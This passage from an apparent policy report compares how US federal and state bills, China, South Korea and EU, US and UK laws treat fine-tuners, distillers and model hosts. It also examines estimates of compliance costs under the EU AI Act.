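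New York's legislature tried to close this gap. The RAISE Act, as it first passed in June 2025, had two definitions of a frontier model. One covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. The other covered any model made by distilling such a model, if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million. This second definition would not have covered a small model that a firm spent $6 million training from scratch, so Reason Foundation's description of the clause as covering smaller models that cost at least $5 million to build is too broad.

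At $100 million for 10^26 operations, $5 million buys about 5 × 10^24, so a distilled model would have counted as a frontier model at a twentieth of the usual compute. Even so, the clause would rarely have affected small firms, because the Act placed its duties on "large developers", defined as those that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. A start-up that spent $6 million distilling one model would have made a frontier model without becoming a large developer. The clause mainly prevented labs from using distillation to exempt their own products from the law.

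The 2026 amendments rewrote the Act around California's definitions and appear to have removed the $5 million route. New York now treats distilled models much the same as California does.

Curl suggests that California may need to count the teacher's compute as well. He concedes that this would be difficult to apply, since the person training the student often doesn't know how much compute the teacher used. The rule would also need a minimum. Otherwise, a hobbyist who trained a small model on a few thousand answers from a frontier chatbot would be counted as using more than 10^26 operations and become a frontier developer. New York solved that problem with a $5 million floor, which any state that wants to cover distillation could copy.

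### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July (H.R. 9925), would replace the revenue test with one based mainly on AI spending. It has three tiers, each of which includes the duties of the tiers below it. The two money tests apply to a company and its affiliates over the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Gross revenue | AI development spending | Main duties added |
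|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Transparency reports; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Safety framework; yearly outside audit; registration and a fee |
| Very large frontier developer | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed independent body, with a report at least every six months |

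The travel company easily passes the revenue test for the large tier, since it takes in more than $500 million a year, but it falls far short of the spending test. That test requires spending $1 billion over three years, an average of about $333 million a year, on developing, training, modifying, securing or evaluating AI. The fine-tuning run would cost a tiny fraction of this, so the company would stay out of the large tier even if the original developer's 2 × 10^26 operations counted as its own.

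A spending test identifies AI companies better than a revenue test. The bill's spending test resembles Ball and Ramakrishnan's entity-based proposal, although they suggested a threshold of $1 billion in one year, and the bill also keeps a compute threshold. Under the bill, a company could still train a model with more than 10^26 operations for about $100 million and remain in the lowest tier, which requires no framework or audit. A lab that had spent billions on research but not yet sold anything could also remain in that tier, because it would not meet the revenue threshold.

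The lowest tier poses a greater risk to small fine-tuners because it has no size test. The bill's link to AI spending applies only to the upper two tiers, although the sponsors say it spares smaller innovators. The bill copies most of SB 53's clause on adding up compute, including the reference to changes "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". SB 53's definition of a developer includes the words "the person has used", but the bill instead refers to an entity that has trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" above the threshold. This difference weakens the best argument for leaving the original lab's compute out of a fine-tuner's total. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Lori Trahan's office says only that the total counts the original run and any later substantial modification.

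If the original training run does count, the three-person firm that fine-tunes a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would be worse off under the federal bill than under SB 53. It would have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, and it could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, with each day a separate violation. SB 53 fines only large developers. The bill sets the same maximum for firms of any size, whereas the EU lowers it for small firms that break its rules on AI systems, though a court would be unlikely to impose the maximum on a firm of three.

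As a partial safeguard, the bill requires a transparency report from a frontier developer only when it deploys a model that is new or includes a "substantial modification", defined as a significant change in how a model is deployed that calls for an assessment of catastrophic risk. Teaching a model about hotel bookings would not normally call for such an assessment. The bill as introduced leaves the detailed criteria to regulators, who would have 180 days after enactment to set them and could state that routine fine-tuning neither makes a model new nor counts as a substantial modification.

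A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the compute, revenue and spending thresholds at least every two years and could raise any of them, but not lower them. This protects small developers because no official could extend the law to them by lowering a threshold. Raising a threshold could also offset the fall in computing prices, which gradually brings more companies above a fixed one.

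But the same provision requires the Under Secretary to set the thresholds to cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk. If improved methods made a model trained with 10^25 operations dangerous, the Under Secretary would have to ask Congress for a new law. That requirement would give small firms certainty, but it is a real weakness given how slowly Congress has dealt with AI so far.

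### Releasing weights under the federal bill

Neither SB 53 nor the federal FRONTIER Act exempts or bans open-weight models. The federal bill lists releasing a model's weights and enabling a new way to fine-tune it as examples of a substantial modification. A lab that already offered a model through an API would therefore need a new transparency report before publishing the weights, if the release called for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. This is sensible, because the lab has little control over the model once the weights are public.

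The incident rules fit open weights less well. SB 53 requires a report when unauthorised access to a model's weights, or unauthorised modification of them, results in death or injury. The FRONTIER Act drops the death-or-injury condition. Unauthorised modification of a closed model suggests a break-in, but for an open-weight model it might include any change that breaches the licence, as some derivatives on Hugging Face do. Taken literally, the FRONTIER Act's clause could require a lab to report within 72 hours of learning that a hobbyist had ignored its licence. Congress probably does not intend this, and could avoid it by limiting the clause to non-public weights, as the bill's cybersecurity section already does.

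The government's strongest power would also be less effective against models that are already public. According to the summary from Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Such an order could stop a developer from releasing further versions, but it would not remove copies that others had already downloaded.

### The dispute over state laws

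The FRONTIER Act would also override (preempt) parts of state law. Preemption was contentious well before the bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported six months later that states were increasingly regulating AI anyway.

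Pressure from the White House had more effect in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed a frontier AI bill there in 2026, and it died in the state senate after the administration sent a letter calling it "unfixable". According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), Fiefia later unseated a state senator.

Obernolte and Trahan published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in early June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. State politicians objected to losing their powers. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reported that on 16 June more than 200 state legislators, split almost evenly between the parties, asked Congress to remove the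 preemption of state laws. The Institute for Law & AI opposed the draft as written but thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

The FRONTIER Act, introduced the following month, would preempt state laws only on transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. The summary from Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the bill's targets. States would keep their general laws, protections for children and rules on how businesses use AI. Their attorneys general could choose to receive the federal incident reports and could sue developers who broke the federal rules.

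Unlike the June draft, the bill puts no time limit on preemption. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation criticised it for "permanently tying the hands of states". If state laws lost their force immediately, there would also be a period with no framework requirement, because large developers would have at least a year after enactment to publish their frameworks. SB 53 itself yields to federal law wherever Congress preempts it.

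Preemption would change little for most derivative developers. They are exempt from all three state laws, and those laws already use the same compute threshold, so a single national rule would save money mainly for the labs. State rules on uses such as hiring are more likely to affect a small firm, and the bill would not preempt them. The exception is a firm that fine-tunes a model above 10^26 operations, because a federal duty with fines would replace its California duty, which has none.

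The bill has not become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it was referred to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce on 23 July, and it was still there in September. One of its sponsors, Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, had hoped the committee would amend and vote on it that month. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reports that he also wanted new requirements for keeping models contained, after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face.

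On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of an updated version and said that the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. The July tiers and definitions may therefore change, including the clause that determines whether a fine-tuner inherits the original lab's compute. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

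## How China and South Korea treat services built on another company's model

Under the US state laws, almost no small developer has duties unless it starts from a very large model. China's rules for generative AI have no compute or revenue threshold. A developer's duties depend on whether it offers a service to the public and whether it has changed the model behind that service. South Korea has a compute threshold for its safety duties, but its other duties apply to AI businesses of any size. The start-up in the earlier example, which continued training an open-weight model, would need an official filing number before opening a chatbot to the Chinese public. In South Korea it could launch the same chatbot without seeking permission, as long as it told users they were using AI and labelled the output.

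### China's two procedures

China still has no general AI law, although its planning agency said in July 2026 that it would speed up work on one, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm 植德律师事务所. The main rules for generative AI are the Interim Measures of 2023, which cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (解 and 赵, 2023) explains that Article 17 requires a safety assessment and a filing from services that can influence public opinion or mobilise society. The official definition of these services, quoted by 李 and 徐 in *一文浅析用户部署或使用DeepSeek等大模型AI需要注意的法律问题*, is broad and includes chat rooms, short videos, information sharing and mini-programs (small apps that run inside larger ones).

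The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, runs a filing procedure for generative AI services and a lighter registration procedure for applications that directly call a model already on file, through an API or by other means.

To file, a firm first gets a form from the CAC's provincial office. It then assesses the safety of its own service and submits a report, along with descriptions of its algorithm and training data, blocked keywords, test questions and user agreements. 广州市工业和信息化局's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide from the Guangzhou city government, also calls for two kinds of test account, one with the firm's extra content filters and one without, which lets officials see what the model produces by itself. The provincial office checks the documents and tests the model, and the national office then does both again. A firm that fails the national review has to start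 over.

Generative products also need a separate algorithm filing, an arrangement that Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) call "dual filing" in *Cybersecurity 2026*. Since 9 November, firms have been able to submit both filings on one website, according to the CAC's notice, *关于互联网新技术新应用信息服务备案系统上线的通告* (2026).

The tests follow a national standard in force since November 2025, which the Georgetown research centre CSET has translated as CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). At least 90% of a model's sampled outputs must be free of 31 listed risks. The standard's reference method calls for:

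- at least 10,000 blocked keywords, updated weekly;
- at least 2,000 questions for testing the model's output, updated monthly;
- at least 500 questions the model should refuse and 500 it should answer.

These minimums are the same for a three-person firm as for Alibaba, except that the number of staff who monitor the service may vary with its scale. The standard is formally a recommendation, and CSET questions how far officials can enforce its stricter parts in such a competitive industry. But a firm that needs a filing number has good reason to follow the standard.

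The first group of risks on the list is political and includes incitement to subvert state power. Other groups cover discrimination, privacy and trade secrets. None specifically covers help with making biological weapons or breaking into computers, so a model can pass and still pose the dangers that US and EU frontier rules address.

The Guangzhou guide describes both procedures as going up to the national office, but the CAC's own notices leave registration to local offices. Registration requires no safety assessment report. Sabio writes in *The Complete Guide to China’s AIGC Registration* that applicants still usually have to show how they filter content and give officials a working product to test, and that they should allow several weeks to several months. Sabio's company, AppInChina, sells help with these applications.

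### When fine-tuning requires a full filing

Firms that write prompts for a filed model or connect it to a database can normally register, while firms that retrain it may have to file. Two lawyers at the firm Jincheng Tongda say in *企业AI备案了吗？* (朱 and 吕, 2026) that substantial training or fine-tuning suggests that a firm needs a full filing if it ends up with a model service it controls independently. The government has published no numerical threshold for substantial fine-tuning. The lawyers suggest considering whether the model's weights have changed, whether its abilities have really changed, who controls it and who is responsible for its output.

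Sabio is stricter than the lawyers and lists any fine-tuning of the weights as a likely reason for a full filing, along with merging, distillation and using adapters to make a distinct model. An afternoon's training could then move a firm into the full filing procedure, though the lawyers' view is that a light fine-tune might not.

The filing rules are also unclear for firms that run an open-weight model on their own servers. If nobody has filed the model, 朱 and 吕 expect the firm to file, even if it has changed nothing. If the model is already on file, it is less clear whether running a private copy counts as "directly calling" it. Sabio thinks such a firm will probably have to file. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Landscape*, which analyses the official lists, groups unmodified local copies with API access, and fine-tuned open models with models trained from scratch. A small firm would have to ask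 its local office before choosing a model.

A fine-tuner that does file may struggle to answer the questions about data. The standard counts pretraining data as training data and calls for records of its source, which a firm that downloaded someone else's weights seldom has. Some fine-tuned models do appear on the official lists, so this problem does not always prevent a successful filing.

The hobbyist may have no duties if they only upload the fine-tuned weights, because the Interim Measures regulate services that generate content for the public, and uploading a file is not obviously such a service. Offering a free public chatbot would be different, because the national standard treats individuals as well as organisations as service providers. Since the hobbyist has changed the weights and runs the model, a full filing looks more likely to be required than registration. A hobbyist without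 a company might be unable to complete either procedure, because local offices typically want a business licence even for registration.

The start-up would almost certainly have to file if it opened its model to the public, because it has trained the model on 500 billion more tokens and controls the result. That training used far too little compute to make the start-up a provider under the EU's one-third test. It could avoid filing by letting only its own staff use the model. Selling only to a few business customers might also work, but Sabio says officials decide such cases one by one.

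A small firm could also give up its own model and build on a filed one through an API. This will be the sensible choice for many small firms, but it makes them more dependent on the labs. The lab must supply proof of its filing and help answer officials' questions, and the firm may need a new registration if the lab withdraws the model. Foreign models not filed in China do not qualify, which is part of what MoFo Tech's *AI Trends For 2026* means by calling China's approach "local-first".

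Company size does not determine which procedure applies, so some very large organisations use the lighter one. The ride-hailing company Didi registered its customer-service assistant this way, and the appliance maker Gree has registered a model. A three-person firm that retrains an open-weight model must use the heavier procedure.

### How many services have filed or registered

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing and 955 applications had completed registration, according to the CAC's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The earlier totals in the table come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), the two lawyers and Sabio.

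| Total at | Filed services | Registered applications |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 30 April 2026 | 868 | 530 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Registrations more than doubled in ten months, while filings grew by two thirds. In September and October, 224 applications registered and 133 services filed. But more services in total have filed, which is the heavier procedure, than have registered, so filing is possible for far more than a handful of labs. The totals count services, and one company may have several. They also leave out firms that failed, gave up or never applied, so they don't measure how hard the process is for a small firm.

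In February 2026, Beijing officials said that one-on-one guidance had cut the average filing time there to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Beijing had 216 filed models by then, more than anywhere else in China, and offices with less practice may be slower.

Firms that skip the procedures now risk enforcement. In April 2026 the CAC began a campaign against misuse of AI, with missing filings and registrations among its first targets. In the first phase, officials acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps and other AI products, though that total includes other violations. 朱 and 吕 describe a company that added a filed model to its product through an API and assumed that the lab's filing covered the product. Local officials disagreed and made the company correct its paperwork.

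### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026, and a decree fills in its details. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) lists the three areas the Act regulates: the safety of high-performance AI, "high-impact" uses, and transparency for generative AI.

Only the first depends on compute, and the decree sets the minimum at 10^26 FLOP of cumulative training compute, the same number as in the US state laws. Developers above it must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life and be able to respond to safety incidents. The hobbyist's and the start-up's models reach about a fifteenth of the minimum, so neither developer has these duties. The travel company builds on a model above the minimum, so it would again have to find out whether the lab's compute counts as its own.

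High-impact AI includes systems that make or strongly influence decisions about people in fields such as lending, insurance, hiring and medicine. Before launch, a business must check whether its product qualifies, and it can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT for an official answer. 이 (2026), a lawyer at Yoon & Yang, writes in the column *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야* that the practical issues are whether the business can explain the system's decisions, whether the system is biased against particular groups, and whether people can supervise it properly. If the hobbyist sold a fine-tuned model as a tool for ranking job applicants, these duties would apply however little compute the training took.

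A business that offers generative AI must tell users in advance that the product runs on AI and must label the product's output. It can put the advance notice on the screen or in its terms, and some labels may be readable only by machines. Realistic artificial sound, images and video need a clearer notice. Exceptions apply where the use of AI is obvious or purely internal.

The Act divides AI businesses into those that develop and provide AI and those that build products or services with another business's AI. A shop that adds a chatbot to its website through a lab's API is in the second group. Neither definition mentions fine-tuning. A start-up that retrains a model and sells access to it seems to belong in the first group. The travel company, which changes a model and then uses it in its own booking service, fits both definitions. The distinction matters little for transparency, because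 the transparency duties apply to both groups. A hobbyist who shares weights for free and runs no business is probably in neither group.

### A year without fines

In its November 2025 *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*, South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT promised at least a year without fines. Yoo (2026), in *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law*, adds that the pause covers fact-finding investigations. The pause could therefore end as early as 22 January 2027.

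*South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reports that the ministry refused requests from some commenters on the draft to suspend the duties themselves. In practice, the pause may differ little from such a suspension. According to ministry documents quoted in a critical analysis published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the pause should have an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium".

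South Korea's fines are low. Park (2026) puts the maximum at 30 million won, about $20,000, or roughly a fiftieth of the maximum under California's SB 53. The grounds for a fine include ignoring a corrective order and refusing an inspection (Cooley, 2026). For a small firm that mislabels some images, the fine is less of a concern than the work of finding out what the law requires.

Many firms evidently find that difficult. *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026) reports that the ministry's support desk had received 461 online enquiries about the Act by late September 2026, 212 of them (46%) about transparency. The ministry had already published detailed guidelines, yet companies remained unsure how to label output and what counted as high-impact. The figures cover only firms that chose to ask and do not separate small firms from large ones, so they show which duties cause confusion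 but not how many small firms comply.

Large companies are complaining too. In October the Federation of Korean Industries, a business lobby, proposed 19 changes to the Act. 박 (2026) reports in *사내용 AI까지 규제?* that the federation objects to applying the same rules to AI used only inside a company as to AI offered to customers. 이 reads the Act more leniently, saying that a company does not become an AI business merely because its staff use a chatbot to summarise documents. A three-person firm will also have trouble interpreting a law that the country's largest companies and a specialist lawyer describe so differently.

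### What a developer does before and after release

| Procedure | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| China, full filing | Assess safety, document the data and model, pass provincial and national tests | Display the filing number, label output, keep keywords and test questions current, reassess after important updates |
| China, registration | Prove that the model is on file, pass a local review | Display the model's name and number, label output, handle complaints |
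| South Korea, generative AI | Check whether the use is high-impact, prepare notices | Tell users about the AI, label output |
| South Korea, high-impact AI | Same check, then arrange for explanations and human oversight | Keep these arrangements working |

In China, a start-up that builds on another company's model has to finish its product, prepare for the tests and then wait, perhaps for two months, before the public can use it. If it retrains the model every month, it may have to repeat its own assessment each time. In South Korea, it can start earning money as soon as it has done its own checks, and the government deals with mistakes later.

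China's tests have one advantage over the EU and US rules, because the 500 questions that a model should refuse directly test whether fine-tuning has weakened its refusals. Officials would apply this test to the start-up's chatbot, though mostly on subjects that matter to the Chinese state. They would probably never test the hobbyist's uploaded weights.

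## What the law asks of model hosts

A hobbyist who only uploads fine-tuned weights often has no legal duties under the AI rules described so far. But lawmakers have begun to impose duties on the sites that host those weights. Most of these duties concern sexual images of real people or of children. None requires a host to check whether a fine-tuned model has lost its safeguards.

### Storing, showing and running models

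A host can store models for download, run them for customers, and show pages with descriptions and sample pictures. Hugging Face does all three. Visitors can try some models in a demo on the model's page, and customers can pay to run one through Inference Endpoints. Replicate, a start-up from Berkeley, lets customers run open-source models in the cloud. In *Moderating model marketplaces*, Gorwa and Veale (2023) studied how Hugging Face, Civitai and the code-sharing site GitHub deal with harmful uploads.

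The law usually protects a business that stores other people's files from liability until the business learns of a specific problem. That protection fits a host that runs a model much less well, because the host helps produce every output.

The site in case D hosts language models from the hobbyist, the start-up and the travel company. It trained none of them, so the US state laws on frontier developers do not apply to it, even though the travel company's model took more than 10^26 operations to train.

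### Who is the provider in the EU

The AI Act's definition of a provider seems to fit the uploader rather than the site, which neither developed any of the three models nor released them under its own name. Gorwa and Veale likewise conclude that the Act treats hosts neither as developers nor as users of AI. They suggest that a host might count as a distributor, a role taken from product-safety law, but this would conflict with the EU rule that protects sites from liability for what their users upload. Distributors' duties under the final Act concern high-risk systems, so whether a host counts as a distributor would matter mainly if the hobbyist uploaded the finished tool for ranking job applicants.

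The site would become the provider of an AI system if it used the start-up's model to run a chatbot on its front page under its own name. It would then have to tell visitors they were talking to a machine. Regulators can also act against a site that is not a provider. Gorwa and Veale note that the EU's general market surveillance rules let authorities order takedowns and require hosts to cooperate.

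### What a notice requires under the Digital Services Act

Most of a host's everyday duties in the EU come from the Digital Services Act (DSA). A host must give people a way to report illegal content and tell the uploader why it removed something. It does not have to search for illegal content, and it risks liability only if it knows of specific illegal content and fails to act quickly. A notice gives the host that knowledge if it is precise enough for a careful business to recognise the illegality without a detailed legal investigation.

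A model is harder to judge this way than a photograph. Researchers cited by Gorwa and Veale found that GPT-J, an open-source language model, had memorised at least 1% of its training data. Gorwa and Veale argue that hosting a model is much like hosting a copyrighted book if a simple prompt reliably makes the model reproduce it. The person who sends the notice would then have to supply the prompt, because the host can't find the text by looking at the weights.

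If someone told the site that the hobbyist's model had lost its safeguards and now answered questions about poisons, the notice would probably have no legal effect, because weak refusals do not in themselves make a model illegal. The site could still remove the model under its own terms.

### The ban on nudification apps

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps* lists three new provisions. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), which described the deal in May, the ban covers systems placed on the market either to make such material or without reasonable measures to prevent it. It also covers deployers, the businesses and public bodies that use such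 systems.

The ban applies to systems, and an adapter fine-tuned to depict one actress does nothing until someone loads it into an image generator. Its uploader could therefore argue that it is only part of a model. Someone who shares it for free may be outside the Act anyway. But a site that lets visitors make pictures with the adapter in their browsers is offering a complete system. On this reading, the ban affects a host's own image generator much more than its download pages. The ban is only days old, so regulators and courts have not yet confirmed or rejected this reading.

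It is also unclear what measures are reasonable for a company that releases the weights of a general image model, because users can remove safeguards after downloading it.

### Removal and liability in the United States

The federal Take It Down Act requires a site to remove an intimate image, along with any known identical copies, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began enforcing this on 19 May 2026, and its *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) confirms that the duty covers fakes as well as real pictures. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) puts the penalty at $53,088 per violation.

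The Act applies to any site or app that "primarily provides a forum" for user-generated content, according to *May 19 Deadline for TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance*, a guide from the law firm Wiley. Civitai's galleries fit this description well, and Hugging Face may fit it too. But the duty is to remove pictures and videos, so a host that deleted a fake nude from a model's page within two days would have complied even if it left up the model that made it.

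California's AB 621, in force since 1 January 2026 according to Digital Policy Alert's *Amendment to Section 1708.86 of the California Civil Code*, reaches further up the supply chain. People shown in sexual deepfakes can sue anyone who knowingly facilitates making or sharing them, or who recklessly aids it. The law singles out the "deepfake pornography service", which California State Assembly staff, in an analysis of a related bill, describe as a site, app or other service whose primary purpose is to create such material. A general model repository has a different primary purpose, but its customers may run such services.

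Under the enacted text in LegiScan's *Bill Text*, a firm whose service keeps a nudification site running, such as a host that rents it processing time, is presumed to be facilitating the abuse if a victim or public prosecutor has sent the firm the required evidence. According to LegiPlex's *Deepfake pornography*, the presumption applies to firms that then fail to act. Victims can recover up to $50,000, or $250,000 where there was malice, according to Daily Journal's *Assembly Bill 621 strengthening protections against deepfake pornography*.

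The case is weaker against a host if the nudification site downloaded the model from it a year ago, because deleting the file now would not stop the site. The host would probably also rely on Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for most content that others provide. A firm whose own machines generate the images has a harder time arguing that someone else provided them.

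### Two offences in the United Kingdom

The UK has gone furthest in outlawing certain models themselves. Under section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, it will be a crime in England and Wales to make, adapt, possess or supply anything made for creating child sexual abuse images, punishable by up to five years in prison. The offence covers electronic information and services, so it applies to both a file of model weights and a site that runs them.

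Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* did not take effect when the Act became law in April 2026. Ministers choose the start date, and in August the official text still marked the section as not in force. Scotland and Northern Ireland have matching offences, which need separate commencement decisions under the Act. There were further commencement regulations by 6 November, so a host should check what is now in force before relying on the delay. Older law may already apply. Gorwa and Veale point out that the UK's ban on indecent images of children covers data that can be converted into a realistic fake photograph, and they think some generative models would qualify.

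A second offence, in force since 29 June 2026, covers nudification tools. Under section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, anyone who makes, adapts or supplies a generator of fake intimate images faces up to three years in prison. A tool counts as such a generator if a reasonable person would see it as one in the circumstances, so an adapter that depicts an actress might be lawful with ordinary sample pictures but criminal with suggestive ones. Unlike the EU ban, the offence has no exception for people who share a tool for free. The accused has a defence if they took all reasonable steps to prevent images from being made without consent.

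Both offences include a defence for hosts that store what users upload. A host commits no crime if it did not know what the file was and removed it promptly on finding out. This defence covers storing and transmitting information but not running a model for customers, so a firm that runs one for them would need one of the other defences.

None of these laws would require the site in case D to do anything about its three language models as they stand. The table gives the likely result under each law now in force if someone uploads a fourth model, an image model fine-tuned to undress people in photographs.

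| Law | The site only stores the file | The site also runs the model |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Must act on a precise notice if the file is clearly illegal | Protection from liability is doubtful |
| EU nudification ban | Probably a matter for the uploader | Probably offering a banned system |
| US Take It Down Act | No duty to remove the file; 48 hours for a sample picture | 48 hours for pictures that users post |
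| California's AB 621 | Low risk unless it knowingly helps | Presumed to be facilitating if it ignores evidence about a customer |
| UK nudification offence | No offence if it did not know and removes the file promptly | Would have to prove it took all reasonable steps |

### How three hosts wrote their own rules

Hosts' own rules cover far more than the law does. Hugging Face had no policy for harmful models in 2022, when a YouTuber uploaded GPT-4chan, a version of GPT-J fine-tuned on posts from a notoriously hateful message board. Its staff considered disabling only the demo, then blocked the model completely. By mid-2023 the company restricted a long list of content, including malware and sexual content made without the consent of the people shown. It also said it would consider where a model came from, how its developers had handled it and how people had used it.

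Hugging Face also restricts models that breach a licence, which can affect developers who build on existing models even if they have broken no law. In 2023 it removed a model that imitated the singing voice of China's leader, Xi Jinping, because the underlying software's licence prohibited political uses. Gorwa and Veale object that such licences are vague and differ widely, and that a site enforcing them has to decide what counts as political.

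Civitai's 2023 rules allowed models of real people but prohibited showing them in any "mature or suggestive context". The site sent every uploaded picture to Amazon software that flags adult content, and a person reviewed new images from models marked as depicting a real person or a minor. But uploaders decided whether to mark their models, so they could avoid this review by leaving them unmarked. That year, Civitai also began letting users offer rewards for models of specific people, which made its rules less credible.

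As of November 2023, Replicate's content policy explicitly covered only how customers used models and what the models produced. It was narrower than Hugging Face's policy but easier to enforce, because a company that runs models can monitor its customers, as a lab with an API can. A repository's operator learns almost nothing about how people use a model after they download it. Hugging Face lets uploaders require contact details before a download, but Gorwa and Veale found that hosts did not verify them, and the two researchers suspected that the step was mostly for show.

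### What a small host can check

A small host can probably manage the duty to respond to notices. Hugging Face's public record of takedown requests from governments and companies had only 10 entries by November 2023, when the site held more than 300,000 repositories. The record excludes ordinary user complaints, but it suggests that formal demands were rare. The 48-hour limit is harder for a one-person site, since someone has to read requests on weekends and holidays.

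A small host would struggle to check every upload. At ten minutes each, reviewing just the celebrity models that Civitai received in December 2024 would have taken about 13 hours a day, and the company had reported fewer than ten employees a year earlier. Large hosts can miss harmful uploads too. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, removed copies of the nudification program DeepNude in 2019, but Gorwa and Veale still found copies there in autumn 2023.

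Software can cheaply search titles and tags, scan sample pictures, and recognise an exact copy of a file the host has already removed. But changing a single parameter, or saving the weights with less precision, produces a file that no longer matches. Uploaders also hide what a model is for. Some on Civitai used coded labels for a person's likeness, so a search for the person's name would have missed those models.

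A host can learn little from a model's weights. Comparing a derivative with its original shows that someone has retrained it, but not on what data. To learn more, the host has to run the model. For the hobbyist's model with 70 billion parameters, this takes about 140 gigabytes of memory at the usual precision, or two high-end chips. A free site can afford to rent them for an hour to run a refusal test on one model, but not on every upload. With an image model, the tester must also guess whom it depicts. Testing for child abuse images is legally risky because the test may produce illegal material, although the UK government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes a defence for testing.

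Checking models can also increase a host's legal exposure. Under the DSA, a host does not lose its protection merely by making voluntary checks. But whatever it finds counts as knowledge it must act on, so a host that never tests its models has less to act on.

Deleting the model is the cheapest way for a host to respond to a doubtful notice. In 2020, GitHub removed youtube-dl, a program for downloading videos, after a complaint from the US recording industry. It restored the program on legal advice and set up a $1 million fund to defend other developers. A small host has no such fund, so it may remove a fine-tuner's model even if the model is lawful. In the EU, the host must give a reason for the removal, but the DSA does not require firms with fewer than 50 staff and at most €10 million in turnover to run an internal appeals system.

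## What compliance costs a small AI developer

A small developer's direct compliance costs come from writing documents, running tests, hiring auditors and consulting lawyers. Rules also burden it indirectly when it has to work out whether a law applies, accept contract terms that a lab wrote to protect itself, or do without a model that a lab has withheld. Public debate has centred on two estimates of direct costs under the EU AI Act, 17% of the price of an AI system and €400,000 for a small business. Both estimates are for firms that sell high-risk systems, such as software for choosing staff. Most people who fine-tune a general-purpose model don't sell such systems, and their direct costs are probably much lower.

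### Where the 17% figure comes from

The European Commission ordered the original calculation before it proposed the Act. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, estimated what an average firm would spend to meet five requirements for one AI product. The requirements covered training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and robustness and accuracy. The team split each one into office tasks, such as reading the rules and holding meetings, and estimated the minutes each task would take. The total was about 343 hours, or €10,977 at €32 an hour. Part of an employee's salary, security tests and extra data brought the yearly cost to

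€10,977 + €12,800 + €5,000 + €500 = €29,277

The 17% is this sum divided by €170,000, the assumed value of a typical AI product, so the percentage falls as the product's value rises. The same work would add 1.7% to a product worth €1.7 million, and it would cost far more than the hobbyist's whole project. Renda and colleagues checked their assumptions at a workshop with large and small businesses, but no firm had yet complied with the Act, so they could not compare their estimates with actual costs.

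CEPS, the think tank that led the study, later objected to how others used it. Its *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) explains that the 17% figure applies only to high-risk systems, which the study assumed were 10% of all AI systems. Even for those systems, the full 17% applies only to a firm that isn't already doing any of the required work.

### Where the €400,000 figure comes from

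The larger figure comes from the Center for Data Innovation, which Tech Monitor describes as part of a pro-industry US think tank. Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* estimates that a business with €10 million in turnover would pay up to €400,000 in compliance costs for one high-risk product, about 40% of its profits.

CEPS thinks Mueller added two costs from the 2021 study, €330,000 to set up a quality management system (written procedures for designing and checking products) and €71,400 a year to maintain it. The sum mixes a one-off cost with a yearly one, and the setup figure is the top of a range that starts at €193,000.

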